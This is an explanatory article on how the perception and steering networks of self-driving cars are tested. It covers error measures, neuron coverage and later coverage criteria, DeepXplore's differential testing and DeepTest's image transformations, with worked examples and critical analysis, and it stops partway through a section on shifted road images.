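# Testing the perception and steering networks of self-driving cars: coverage and input-novelty criteria

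## What is being tested, and why ordinary code coverage does not help

Self-driving cars rely on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some of these networks identify what is in a camera image, and others turn the image directly into a steering command. Engineers test them by running them on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Nobody can run every possible input, so engineers need a rule, called a test adequacy criterion, for judging whether their tests are good enough. Many criteria measure coverage, the share of a predefined set of targets, such as lines of code, that the tests reach. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers that apply coverage to neural networks, the earliest from 2017. It is still an open question whether a high score on such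 a criterion means that the tests find the failures that matter on the road.

### Three systems a tester may face

A steering model takes camera images and outputs a steering angle. The standard example is Dave-2, which Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues built at Nvidia and described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). It takes the image from one forward-facing camera and outputs $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres, because $r$ would be infinite on a straight road. The network was trained only to imitate human steering, without labels for lanes or road edges. Nvidia had recorded about 72 hours of human driving for this purpose by March 2016.

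The Dave-2 network used in testing papers is usually a copy trained on different data from the original. Udacity, an online education company, ran a self-driving challenge and published a dataset of frames from a camera behind the windscreen, each labelled with the steering wheel angle the driver applied at that moment. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) trained three variants of Dave-2 on 101,396 training images from this dataset and held back 5,614 for testing. The other network regularly tested is Chauffeur, which came third in the Udacity challenge. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built the testing tool DeepTest, describe it as two networks in sequence. The first extracts features from each image. The second, an LSTM (a network with a memory for sequences), predicts the steering angle from the features of the previous 100 frames, whereas Dave-2 uses a single image.

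A perception model identifies what is in the sensor data and leaves driving decisions to other software. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020) studies one that Hyundai trained for semantic segmentation, which means assigning a class to every pixel. The model takes frames of 512 by 336 pixels from fisheye cameras and sorts the pixels into 12 classes (14 in a later version), including white, blue and yellow lane lines, several types of road marking, vehicles and road surface. It classifies them on a coarse grid of 64 by 42 cells, each covering eight by eight pixels, and then enlarges the result.

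Networks like these are parts of a complete driving system. Waymo (2024) describes its system as lidar, radar, cameras and microphones, with software that perceives the surroundings, predicts what other road users will do and plans the journey. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that the system had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. In a system with this many parts, a perception error may do no harm because the planner would have slowed the car anyway, and a crash may happen even when each part worked as intended.

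### Neurons, weights and error measures

A neuron is a small computing unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common one, ReLU, replaces any negative sum with zero. A neuron's output for a given image is called its activation value. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Dave-2 has nine layers: one that normalises the image, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. Neurons in a convolutional layer apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The network has about 250,000 parameters, which are its weights and other adjustable numbers.

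The training set is the collection of examples, each with its recorded answer, from which the network gets those weights. A training algorithm compares the network's output with the recorded answer and nudges the weights to shrink the difference, over and over. For steering models the usual measure of the difference is the mean squared error (MSE). With $n$ images, recorded angles $\hat\theta_i$ and predicted angles $\theta_i$,

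$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)^2 .$$

Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, but averaging over many frames dilutes them. A model that is one degree off on 999 frames and twenty degrees off on the thousandth has an MSE of about 1.4. A model that is 1.2 degrees off on every frame has about the same MSE, but only the first model is likely to leave the road.

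The MSE also depends on the unit of the angle, so values from different papers can rarely be compared. Pei and colleagues report an "accuracy" of 99.91% for their main Dave-2 copy. They define accuracy as 1 minus the MSE, so this means that the MSE is 0.0009, not that the model steers correctly on 9,991 images out of 10,000. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) reports an MSE of 0.09 for a trained Dave-2 taken from the DeepXplore project. Different units are one possible explanation for the gap.

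For segmentation the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), calculated for each class:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

Here $TP$ counts the pixels that the model correctly assigned to the class, $FP$ those it assigned wrongly and $FN$ those it missed. Suppose 1,000 pixels show vehicles, and the model labels 900 of them as vehicles, along with 200 pixels of road. The IoU is 900/(900 + 200 + 100), or 0.75. Because pixels are counted across the whole test set, a nearby lorry affects the score far more than a distant cyclist. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, therefore added a version that gives the pixels of small objects more weight. When they halved the resolution of the correct labels, ordinary IoU hardly changed, but the weighted score clearly fell.

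### Branch coverage on five lines of code

In ordinary software a coverage criterion does something quite concrete. Take a function that decides whether to brake, given the speed in km/h and the gap to the car ahead in metres:

```
def should_brake(speed, gap):
    limit = 15
    if speed > 50:
        limit = 40
    return gap < limit
```

The `if` can go two ways, so the program has two branches, and branch coverage is the share of branches that the tests take. A test with speed 30 and gap 20 takes one of them, so coverage is 50%. Suppose the programmer typed 4 instead of 40 in the fourth line. Tests at low speed will never reveal the mistake, but coverage will stay at 50%, so the tester knows to try the other branch. A second test, with speed 80 and gap 20, raises coverage to 100%, and the function wrongly returns "don't brake".

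That result exposes the error only because somebody knows that a car at 80 km/h with 20 metres to spare should brake. Whatever supplies this verdict, such as a person, a specification or another program, is called the test oracle, and coverage does not replace it. Full coverage also does not prove that the code is right. If the longer limit should apply from 45 km/h instead of 50, both tests still pass on the corrected program and the wrong threshold goes undetected. A high coverage score is therefore only weak reassurance, though a low one is a clear warning.

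Unlike the five-line program, Dave-2 runs the same lines of code for every image. The code takes the image, applies each layer's weights and activation function in turn, and returns the final number. The distinctions that the five-line program makes with an `if` are in Dave-2's weights, which the code only multiplies by. Pei and colleagues found that ten randomly picked test images executed 100% of the lines of Python code for each of their three Dave-2 variants. The same images gave a neuron coverage (the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one input) of only 2.5%, 3.1% and 3.9%.

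The comparison shows that code coverage reaches its maximum almost at once and then cannot be used to distinguish good test sets from poor ones. It does not show that neuron coverage can be used to do so. The case against code coverage hardly depends on the percentages, though. Pei and colleagues also found that a Dave-2 network correctly steers left on one road image but steers right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of it, even though both images run exactly the same code.

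Code coverage is still useful for the large amount of ordinary software around the networks. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 people who test or study driving systems. Among those working on control modules, which turn a planned path into steering and braking, 62.5% reported using classical control algorithms.

### Why driving networks are hard to judge

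Most road images have no single correct steering angle. A driver can take a bend a little wider or tighter, and the angle in the dataset records what one person did on one occasion. Tian and colleagues note that a strict oracle therefore flags harmless deviations as errors, while a lenient one misses real errors. They instead compare the outputs for an image and an altered copy of it, using a rule about how far the two may differ (a metamorphic relation). The training labels also involve some choice. Nvidia's engineers added artificially shifted images to Dave-2's training set and labelled each with the command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. Allowing three seconds would have given gentler, equally defensible labels.

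Steering labels are free because the car records them, but people have to label segmentation images by hand. Cordts and colleagues needed more than an hour and a half per image for their finely labelled set of 5,000, or over 7,500 hours in total. When two people labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels, so even this oracle is slightly imprecise. Hyundai keeps its labelling costs confidential, but Kim and colleagues made an estimate from Google's public price list. With five to ten segments per image, three workers on each and 24 frames a second, one second of video costs roughly 300 to 600 dollars to label. At these prices, a criterion would pay for itself just by picking out the images worth labelling.

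The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. A colour image of 512 by 336 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take $256^{516{,}096}$ forms. Almost all of them are noise, and no formula picks out those that a car might meet. Even among real road scenes, the dangerous ones are rare. Pei and colleagues cite two crashes involving situations that they say were missing from the companies' test sets. In one, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a white trailer against a bright sky, and in the other, a Google car hit a bus after predicting that it would yield. Common practice in building datasets makes the shortage worse. Cordts and colleagues deliberately recorded nothing in heavy rain or snow, and dropped the rarest of their 30 classes from the benchmark, which left 19. The Hyundai study set aside toll-gate markings because only 32 images in its first test set contained any. Such choices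 are sensible for measuring average performance but make rare failures harder to find. Waymo (2026) now generates rare scenes in simulation, including a tornado and an elephant on the road, because recording them at scale is almost impossible.

A steering command also changes what the camera records next. If the car drifts a little to the left, the next image comes from further left, perhaps from a position that no careful human driver ever took and no training image shows. Bojarski and colleagues warn that a network trained only on normal human driving will slowly drift off the road, which is why they added the shifted images. They scored Dave-2 by letting it steer, first in simulation and then on real roads. Their simulator warps recorded video to match the position where the network's own steering would have put the car. It counts an intervention whenever the car strays more than a metre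 from the lane centre, and it charges six seconds for each:

$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1-\frac{\text{interventions}\times 6\ \text{s}}{\text{elapsed time in s}}\right)\times 100 .$$

Ten interventions in 600 seconds make 90%. An MSE calculated on stored images contains no information of this kind.

### How driving systems are built now

Dave-2 is ten years old, and the systems on the road are now very different from it. Three designs are in current use, and they are often mixed.

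A modular stack divides the work among separate components for perception, prediction, planning and control. Liao and colleagues found that 80% of the people they surveyed worked on systems of this type. Engineers can test each component separately, but *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) points out that errors accumulate from one component to the next. The other 20% of those surveyed worked on end-to-end systems, in which a single network maps sensor data to driving actions. Dave-2 is an early and very small example; its successors usually output a planned path, and often the speed too.

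Vision-language-action models add a language model to the end-to-end design, so the system can take in text and give reasons for a manoeuvre. Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super, announced in August 2026, joins a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to a 2-billion-parameter part that produces actions. Nvidia shrinks it to about 2 billion parameters to fit in a car, where a separate layer chooses in real time between its proposed path and a classical stack's, according to Nikkei Business Special's report on the E2E Autonomous Driving Summit (2026). A consultant at the same event called such hybrids of hand-written rules and end-to-end AI the mainstream of development. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes a mixed design, with a fast encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions and a slower vision-language model for scenes that need interpretation.

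Alpamayo 2 Super has 136,000 times as many parameters as Dave-2, and the version for the car has 8,000 times as many. The policy in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a deliberately compact open model, has 68 million parameters, about 270 times as many as Dave-2. Nvidia trained the first Alpamayo on 80,000 hours of driving, compared with 72 hours for Dave-2.

Published research on coverage has mostly used small-scale examples. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, 64 of the 89 papers used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and nine used the Udacity images. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, received comparatively little attention. Neuron-based criteria also require white-box testing, in which the tester can read the network's internal values, but none of the end-to-end testers Liao and colleagues surveyed reported doing it.

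## Counting activated neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in 2017 as a counterpart to line coverage. It is the oldest criterion in Guo and colleagues' survey, and many later criteria refine it or try to fix it.

### The formula on five neurons

Let $N$ be the set of neurons in the network, $T$ the set of test images and $t$ the threshold. Then

$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ s(n,x)>t\ \text{for at least one}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

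(The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper has "for all" in place of "for at least one", but the text makes clear that one image is enough.) Here $s(n,x)$ is the scaled output of neuron $n$ on image $x$. Different layers can produce numbers of very different sizes, so Pei and colleagues rescale each layer $L$ to run from 0 to 1:

$$s(n,x)=\frac{\mathrm{out}(n,x)-\min_{m\in L}\mathrm{out}(m,x)}{\max_{m\in L}\mathrm{out}(m,x)-\min_{m\in L}\mathrm{out}(m,x)}.$$

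They do this separately for every image, so in a fully connected layer some neuron always scores 1 and some neuron always scores 0.

A neuron in a fully connected layer outputs one number, but a convolutional layer's shared weights produce a grid of numbers called a feature map. Tian and colleagues treat each map as the output of a single neuron and take its average. Counted this way, the main Dave-2 copy has 1,560 neurons, although the first convolutional layer in Nvidia's design alone outputs 24 maps of 31 by 98 values, or nearly 73,000 numbers. Averaging keeps the count manageable but discards position. A nine-cell map with a 9 in one cell and zeros elsewhere has the same average as a map full of ones. A distant pedestrian, who affects only a few cells, may hardly change the average.

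Suppose five neurons, A to E, form one fully connected layer, and a tester runs three images through it. The table gives the raw outputs, with the scaled outputs in brackets.

| Image | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, day | 4 (1) | 0 (0) | 1 (0.25) | 2 (0.5) | 1 (0.25) |
| Left bend, day | 2 (0.25) | 8 (1) | 0 (0) | 4 (0.5) | 2 (0.25) |
| Straight road, night | 0.2 (0.5) | 0 (0) | 0.4 (1) | 0.1 (0.25) | 0.1 (0.25) |

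Tian and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2, where the first image covers A, C, D and E, the left bend adds B, and coverage is 100%. Pei and colleagues used 0.75 when they compared neuron coverage with code coverage. At 0.75 each image covers only one neuron (A, B and C in turn), and coverage is 60%. A tester who keeps only the images that raise coverage would therefore discard the night image at 0.2 but keep it at 0.75.

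The night image also shows a side effect of the scaling. Neuron C outputs only 0.4 there but counts as fully active because every other neuron in the layer outputs less. In the first image, it outputs 1 but falls well below the higher threshold.

### DeepXplore: testing by disagreement

Coverage does not show whether a network's output is correct, so Pei and colleagues' tool DeepXplore compares several networks trained for the same task. If one steers left and the others steer right when given the same image, at least one is probably wrong. The tool can therefore find likely errors without anyone labelling the image. Software engineers have long used this method, called differential testing, on compilers and other programs.

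For driving, Pei and colleagues used their three Dave-2 variants. One copies Nvidia's design. Another omits the first normalisation layer and starts training from differently scaled weights. The third is a smaller network of 844 neurons, with dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. DeepXplore then works as follows:

1. It takes a seed image on which all the networks agree.
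2. It picks one network, $F_j$, at random as the one to push away from the rest.
3. It picks a neuron $n$ that no test has activated so far, and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the objective below.
4. It nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the objective fastest, within the permitted kinds of change.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the networks disagree, saves the image, records which neurons it activated and moves on to the next seed. It stops at the desired coverage.

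The objective is

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2 f_n(x),$$

where $c$ is the class on which the networks first agreed, $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ assigns to it, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the chosen neuron. The sum holds the other networks to their original answer, the middle term drives $F_j$ away from it, and the last term activates the neuron. This repeated climbing is gradient ascent. It uses the same calculus as training, except that training adjusts the weights for a fixed image and DeepXplore adjusts the image for fixed weights. In the driving runs $\lambda_1$ was 1 and $\lambda_2$ was 0.1, so the search put much less weight on activating neurons than on disagreement. The formula is written for classifiers. A steering model outputs a single number, and there the disagreement that Pei and colleagues describe is a left turn against a right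 turn.

Without restrictions, the search could cover the image in noise that no camera would record. Pei and colleagues therefore allowed only three kinds of change. A lighting change makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount. An occlusion change alters only the pixels inside one small rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the lens. A dirt change can only darken several tiny patches. None of these changes alters the shape of the road or adds a vehicle. DeepTest, a tool by Tian and colleagues, added rain, fog and camera shifts.

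In the main driving experiment, DeepXplore could change only the lighting. Starting from 2,000 random seeds, it found 1,720 disagreements for the main Dave-2 copy, and 1,866 and 1,930 for the other two networks. Finding the first disagreement took about half a second on a laptop. Brightness alone caused strikingly many disagreements, but nobody checked how many of the steering angles would have taken a car off the road.

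Pei and colleagues warn against reading much into the number of disagreements, because tiny variations on one bad image can produce any number of them with the same cause. The coverage term is meant to prevent this by making the tests more varied. To test this, they ran DeepXplore on handwritten digits three times with the term and three times without. With the term, the tool found 10 to 14% fewer disagreements, neuron coverage was little more than one percentage point higher, and the altered images lay 7 to 30% further from their seeds. They take the greater distance as a sign of diversity, but it is a weak measure because images can all move far from their seeds in much the same direction.

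DeepXplore reached 100% neuron coverage on the driving networks in 10 to 12 seconds, from only 12 seeds, but Pei and colleagues left out the fully connected layers because some neurons in those layers are very hard to activate. The five convolutional layers in Nvidia's design have 236 feature maps in total, so for the main Dave-2 copy the 100% applies to roughly 15% of the neurons.

Differential testing also misses any mistake that all the networks make, as Pei and colleagues acknowledge. They consider this unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently. That independence is doubtful for these three, which share a basic design and learned from the same Udacity recordings. If a kind of road is missing from the recordings, all three may well get it wrong. Very similar networks also slow the search down. When the training sets of two digit recognisers differed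 by only one example in 60,000, DeepXplore stopped after 1,000 steps without finding a disagreement.

### DeepGauge's finer measures

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, objected to both the single threshold and the scaling by image. Neurons differ greatly in their usual output, so a neuron that stays around 0.9 easily passes a threshold of 0.5, while one that never exceeds 0.1 cannot. Ma and colleagues found that neuron coverage, at four thresholds from 0 to 0.75, was almost the same on ordinary test images as with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to make a network err.

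Their alternative is to run the training set through the network once and record each neuron's lowest and highest outputs, $\mathrm{low}_n$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$. They then compare the neuron's unscaled outputs on test images with this range. Several measures use this comparison.

**k-multisection neuron coverage** divides each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections and gives the share of all sections that the tests reach:

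$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}(\text{sections of } n \text{ reached by } T)}{k\,|N|}.$$

**Neuron boundary coverage** is the fraction of the neurons' training minimums and maximums that the tests go beyond. If $U$ of the $|N|$ neurons exceed their training maximum on at least one test and $L$ fall below their training minimum on at least one, the coverage is $(U+L)/(2|N|)$. **Strong neuron activation coverage** counts only the neurons that exceed their maximum, so it equals $U/|N|$.

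**Top-k neuron coverage** is the share of neurons that rank among the $k$ most active in their layer on at least one test. It does not use the training range. Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of most active neurons across all layers.

For the five neurons above, suppose that training produced the ranges in the next table, and let $k$ be 4.

| Neuron | Range in training | Outputs on the three images | Quarters reached |
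|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 5 | 4, 2, 0.2 | first, second, fourth |
| B | 0 to 6 | 0, 8, 0 | first |
| C | 0 to 3 | 1, 0, 0.4 | first, second |
| D | 0 to 10 | 2, 4, 0.1 | first, second |
| E | 0 to 6 | 1, 2, 0.1 | first, second |

The tests reach 10 of the 20 quarters, so 4-multisection coverage is 50%. Neuron B's output of 8 is above its training maximum, so it belongs to no quarter. It counts towards boundary coverage (1 of 10, or 10%) and strong activation coverage (1 of 5, or 20%). The left bend is therefore the only image that produced an output outside a neuron's training range, which plain neuron coverage could not have shown. Boundary coverage cannot exceed 50% here because all five training minima are zero and a ReLU neuron's output cannot be negative.

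These measures replace one arbitrary threshold with other choices that affect the score. On LeNet-4, a digit recogniser with 148 neurons, the ordinary test set scored 70.4% with 1,000 sections per neuron and 39.7% with 10,000. Boundary coverage fell from 9.1% to 0.7% when Ma and colleagues moved the limits outwards by half a standard deviation. The score also depends on the size of the test set, because each image can reach at most one section per neuron. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they used 5,000 images and up to 10,000 sections per neuron, so the highest possible score with 10,000 sections was 50%. VGG-19, one of the two networks they tested on ImageNet, scored 13.5%.

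Unlike neuron coverage, the new measures rose when Ma and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial images to the 10,000 ordinary ones. On LeNet-4, one type of adversarial image raised strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7% and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. However, adding images can never lower coverage, and another 10,000 ordinary images might have produced part of the rise. Top-k patterns have a different problem on large networks. The 5,000 ImageNet photographs produced 4,999 patterns in both networks, so the measure did little more than count images. None of these experiments used a driving network.

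### Is an activated neuron like an executed line?

Pei and colleagues justify neuron coverage by comparing neurons to program statements. Each statement transforms the results of earlier statements and passes on its own result. Each neuron does the same with the outputs of earlier neurons, and it tends to respond to its own feature of the image. A neuron that no test activates would then resemble a statement that no test executes, because the rule it learned has not been tested.

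In a digit recogniser with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common on average, while two images of different digits had only 46. The set of active neurons therefore depends on what the image shows, so a test set that activates more neurons is likely to be more varied in some respect.

Unlike a program, which may skip some lines of code on a given run, a network computes every neuron for every image. A neuron below the threshold still passes its output on, and that output can change the steering angle. Pei and colleagues note that a neuron loses all influence only when its output is zero. In the worked example, neuron D outputs 4 on the left bend, equal to neuron A's highest output, yet it remains uncovered at a threshold of 0.75.

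An uncovered line is also much more informative than an uncovered neuron. In the braking function, the uncovered branch began with `if speed > 50`, so the tester knew to try a higher speed. A neuron has no such condition, and Pei and colleagues concede that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular object or property. There may also be no real road image that would activate the uncovered neuron.

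Neuron coverage also does not record which neurons activate together, as their own example shows. They imagine a network that recognises faces and cars, with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. A clown's red nose activates both, and the network mistakes the clown for a car. They argue that ordinary tests would probably miss this error because red noses are rare. But a test set with one ordinary face and one red car also activates both neurons, so coverage of these two neurons would be complete without an image of a clown.

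In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues tested how quickly coverage rises as inputs become more varied. They trained ten small digit recognisers and measured coverage first on images of the digit 0 alone, then on 0 and 1, and so on. They counted a neuron as activated if its output was above zero. In all ten networks, the zeros alone gave more than 90% neuron coverage, so adding the other nine digits could raise it by less than 10 percentage points. Two-section multisection coverage rose just as fast. By contrast, Pei and colleagues' full test set of 10,000 images, with all ten digits, covered only 57.7% of the neurons in their smallest recogniser. The two studies used different networks and different activation rules, and the five-neuron example shows how much the choice of rule can affect coverage.

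Sun and colleagues argue that neuron counts are weak because they don't capture cause and effect between layers. They modelled their replacement on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which the avionics standard DO-178C requires for certain software. Suppose a program brakes if it detects an obstacle or a red light. MC/DC requires tests showing that the obstacle and the light can each change the decision alone. For networks, they consider pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Two test inputs cover a pair if the first neuron switches on or off between them, no other neuron in its layer does, and the second neuron also switches. The change in the second neuron can then be traced to the first. They call this sign-sign coverage, and they proved that any test set that fully achieves it also achieves full neuron coverage.

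In the digit experiment, sign-sign coverage rose roughly in line with the number of digits included and stayed far from complete even with all ten. That is closer to what a tester needs, but there are many more pairs to cover than neurons. A layer of 100 neurons that feeds a layer of 50, as in Dave-2, gives 5,000 pairs, compared with 150 neurons. Sun and colleagues could generate tests for nearly all pairs in their small networks, but on the large image classifier VGG-16 they sampled 2,000 pairs, using groups of neurons in the earlier layer. The digit experiment measured variety by the number of digits, which has no obvious equivalent for a steering model because its images do not come in classes.

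### How the family has grown

By April 2025, Guo and colleagues had listed several dozen criteria that use a network's internal values. Of those for feedforward networks, in which data flows in one direction, a third are still based on individual neurons, 27% on whole layers, 35% on paths through several layers, and 4% on the connections between neurons.

Many of the additions address one of the weaknesses above. TensorFuzz (2019) drops the on/off distinction and counts an input as new if a layer's outputs are far enough from all those already seen. DeepImportance (2020) identifies the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions and covers only combinations of their typical values. DeepCon (2021) multiplies each neuron's output by the weight of its connection to the next layer, so a strong output with a negligible weight no longer counts. NeuraL Coverage (2023) measures how much a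 layer's neurons vary over the test set, both individually and together. FalsifyAI (2023) targets controllers that run continuously. One of its measures requires a neuron to stay active for a set time, which suits a moving car better than checking a single frame. Surprise coverage (2019) compares a test's activations with those of the training images.

Choosing settings remains a problem. Of the criteria for feedforward networks in Guo and colleagues' table, only neuron boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage and NeuraL Coverage need no value chosen by the tester. Some criteria also cannot be applied to steering without changes. Neuron path coverage (2022), for example, finds the chains of neurons behind each class of answer, but a steering network that outputs an angle has no classes. Guo and colleagues suggest treating the training data as a whole instead of dividing it into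 classes. Such criteria would then work for steering, but they would no longer distinguish between types of decision.

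## Generating road images and judging the steering answer

DeepTest, by Tian and colleagues, needs only one network to find a likely error, whereas DeepXplore needs several. DeepTest alters recorded road images, uses neuron coverage to decide which altered images to keep, and checks the model's steering angle against a metamorphic relation.

### Nine transformations and a greedy search

DeepTest can change an image in nine ways. It changes brightness by adding a constant to every pixel and contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant. It can also shift the image sideways and down, or enlarge, slant or rotate it. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and stacked Photoshop filters add fog or rain. Tian and colleagues tried ten settings for each transformation except fog and rain, such as rotations of 3 to 30 degrees and shifts of 10 to 100 pixels.

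They tested three models from the Udacity challenge: Chauffeur, Rambo (second place) and Epoch (sixth place). Rambo merges the outputs of three convolutional networks and takes the differences between consecutive images as its input. Epoch is a single convolutional network, which they trained themselves because no trained copy was public.

Different transformations tended to activate different neurons, except in Chauffeur's LSTM, where single transformations changed very little. Combining transformations should therefore raise coverage further, but there are far too many combinations to try them all. DeepTest uses a greedy search, which keeps whatever helps at each step:

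1. It takes the top image from a stack that at first holds only the seed images.
2. It picks two transformations with random settings. If any transformations have already worked on this image, one of the two comes from that list.
3. It applies both and checks whether the new image raises coverage.
4. If so, it saves the new image, adds both transformations to the list and puts the image on top of the stack. If not, it counts a failed try.
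5. After a set number of failed tries, it moves on to the next image in the stack.

Saved images return to the stack, so the search can transform them repeatedly. The published algorithm does not limit the total distortion or check that the road is still recognisable.

The table shows the neuron coverage that Tian and colleagues achieved from 100 seed images.

| Network | Seed images only | 7,000 images with one transformation each | Guided search |
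|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur, convolutional part | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, first network | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Rambo, second network | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, third network | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The search raised coverage efficiently, needing only 254 images for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the guidance, because the guided images combine transformations while the 7,000 others do not, and there was no run with random combinations for comparison.

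The search may also favour the wrong transformations, those most likely to change the correct steering angle. In Chauffeur's convolutional part, rotating an image typically raised its coverage by 134%, slanting it by 113% and shifting it by 99%, compared with 67% for changing its brightness and 28% for blurring it. A search that rewards newly activated neurons will therefore tend to keep these geometric changes.

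### Does coverage follow the steering angle?

To justify the search, Tian and colleagues compared each image's neuron coverage with the model's steering angle. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises with another. The correlation was -0.10 for Chauffeur, -0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch. They concluded that coverage can be a good approximation of how diverse the inputs and outputs are.

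Two of these correlations are close to zero. They are statistically significant, but with enough images even a tiny correlation is. At -0.10, an image's rank in coverage accounts for about 1% of the variation in its rank by steering angle. Epoch's correlation is strong, but because steering angles have a sign, it means that images steered to one side activate more neurons than images steered to the other. This doesn't measure variety, because two images can activate the same number of neurons without sharing any. In a direct comparison of left and right turns, the difference in coverage was negligible for Chauffeur and Rambo and small for Epoch.

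### An inequality in place of the correct angle

Since demanding exactly the same steering angle would be too strict, Tian and colleagues relaxed the relation to

$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta_{ti})^2\le\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}.$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's angle for original image $i$, $\theta_{ti}$ is the model's angle for the transformed image, and $\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses $\lambda$.

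Suppose the driver steered at 0.10 on an image. Angles are scaled so that 1 is the car's maximum of 25 degrees, so 0.10 is 2.5 degrees. Chauffeur's MSE is 0.06, so with $\lambda=5$ the squared error may reach 0.30. If Chauffeur outputs 0.50 on a foggy copy of the image, the squared error is $(0.10-0.50)^2=0.16$, and the image passes. If it outputs 0.70, the squared error is 0.36, and DeepTest reports an error.

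This is a very lenient test. If the MSE is on the same scale as the angles, the model can be off by $\sqrt{0.30}$, or nearly 14 degrees, before DeepTest reports an error. Even $\lambda=1$ allows about 6 degrees. The test also allows larger errors from a worse model. Epoch's MSE is 0.10, so with $\lambda=5$ it can be off by almost 18 degrees.

The relation also compares the model's output with the human driver's steering, not with the model's output on the original image. If Chauffeur outputs 0.70 on both the clear and the foggy image, DeepTest reports an error even though the fog didn't change the output.

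For the simple transformations there is a second condition, because a large rotation may change the correct angle. DeepTest counts errors only for transformations and settings that satisfy

$$|\mathrm{MSE}_{(\mathrm{trans},\mathrm{param})}-\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{org}}|\le\varepsilon.$$

The model's average error on images transformed in this way must stay close to its average error on the originals. But the average error can rise either because the correct angle has changed or because the model performs badly on the transformed images, which is what a tester wants to find. With $\varepsilon=0.03$, Chauffeur's MSE may rise to 0.09. Each reported error exceeds 0.30, so at most 30% of the images can produce errors. If a change in brightness made Chauffeur fail on half of all images, DeepTest would therefore leave that setting out of the count.

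### Where the 6,339 errors come from

With $\lambda=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.03$, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. Tian and colleagues then looked through them by hand and judged 130 to be false positives, meaning that the model's answer was in fact safe. (Their running text gives the fog and rain totals the wrong way round. The figures below are from their tables.)

| Source of images | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total | False positives |
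|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 | 130 |

Fog on Rambo alone produced 65% of the errors. As with DeepXplore's disagreements, they may all have the same cause.

Only 13% of the errors came from the coverage-guided search, but the search created just 1,339 images in the coverage experiment. If its 820 errors came from those images, well over half of the images produced errors. This high rate may be due more to heavy distortion than to the choice of neurons, because guided images can combine several transformations and did not have to meet the condition on average error.

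The totals also depend heavily on $\lambda$. As it rises from 1 to 10, the number of errors from simple transformations falls from 23,391 to 3. The number from fog falls only from 9,018 to 2,801, which means that many fog errors are very large. The average squared error was 0.41 on the reported images and 0.035 on their originals, but DeepTest had selected the reported images for their large errors.

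The false-positive rate is only 2%, but it varies widely. For example, 11 of Rambo's 27 rain errors were false positives. The researchers themselves judged which errors were false positives, and they call this check subjective and approximate. No car or simulator acted on the steering angles.

Finally, Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with foggy and rainy images added to its training data. Its MSE fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 on rain and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the original images. They had randomly split the images from one recording, using 66% for training and the rest for testing. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so the retrained model had probably seen near-copies of many test images. The experiment suggests that fog and rain images are useful for training, but it does not test coverage, because the images were not chosen using coverage.

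### When a moved road needs a different angle

Adding fog to an image doesn't move the road, so the driver's original steering angle is still a reasonable answer. Shifting the image can change the correct angle. If the road is straight and DeepTest shifts the image to the right, the result is similar to what a camera would record if the car had drifted to the left of its lane, so the car should steer right.

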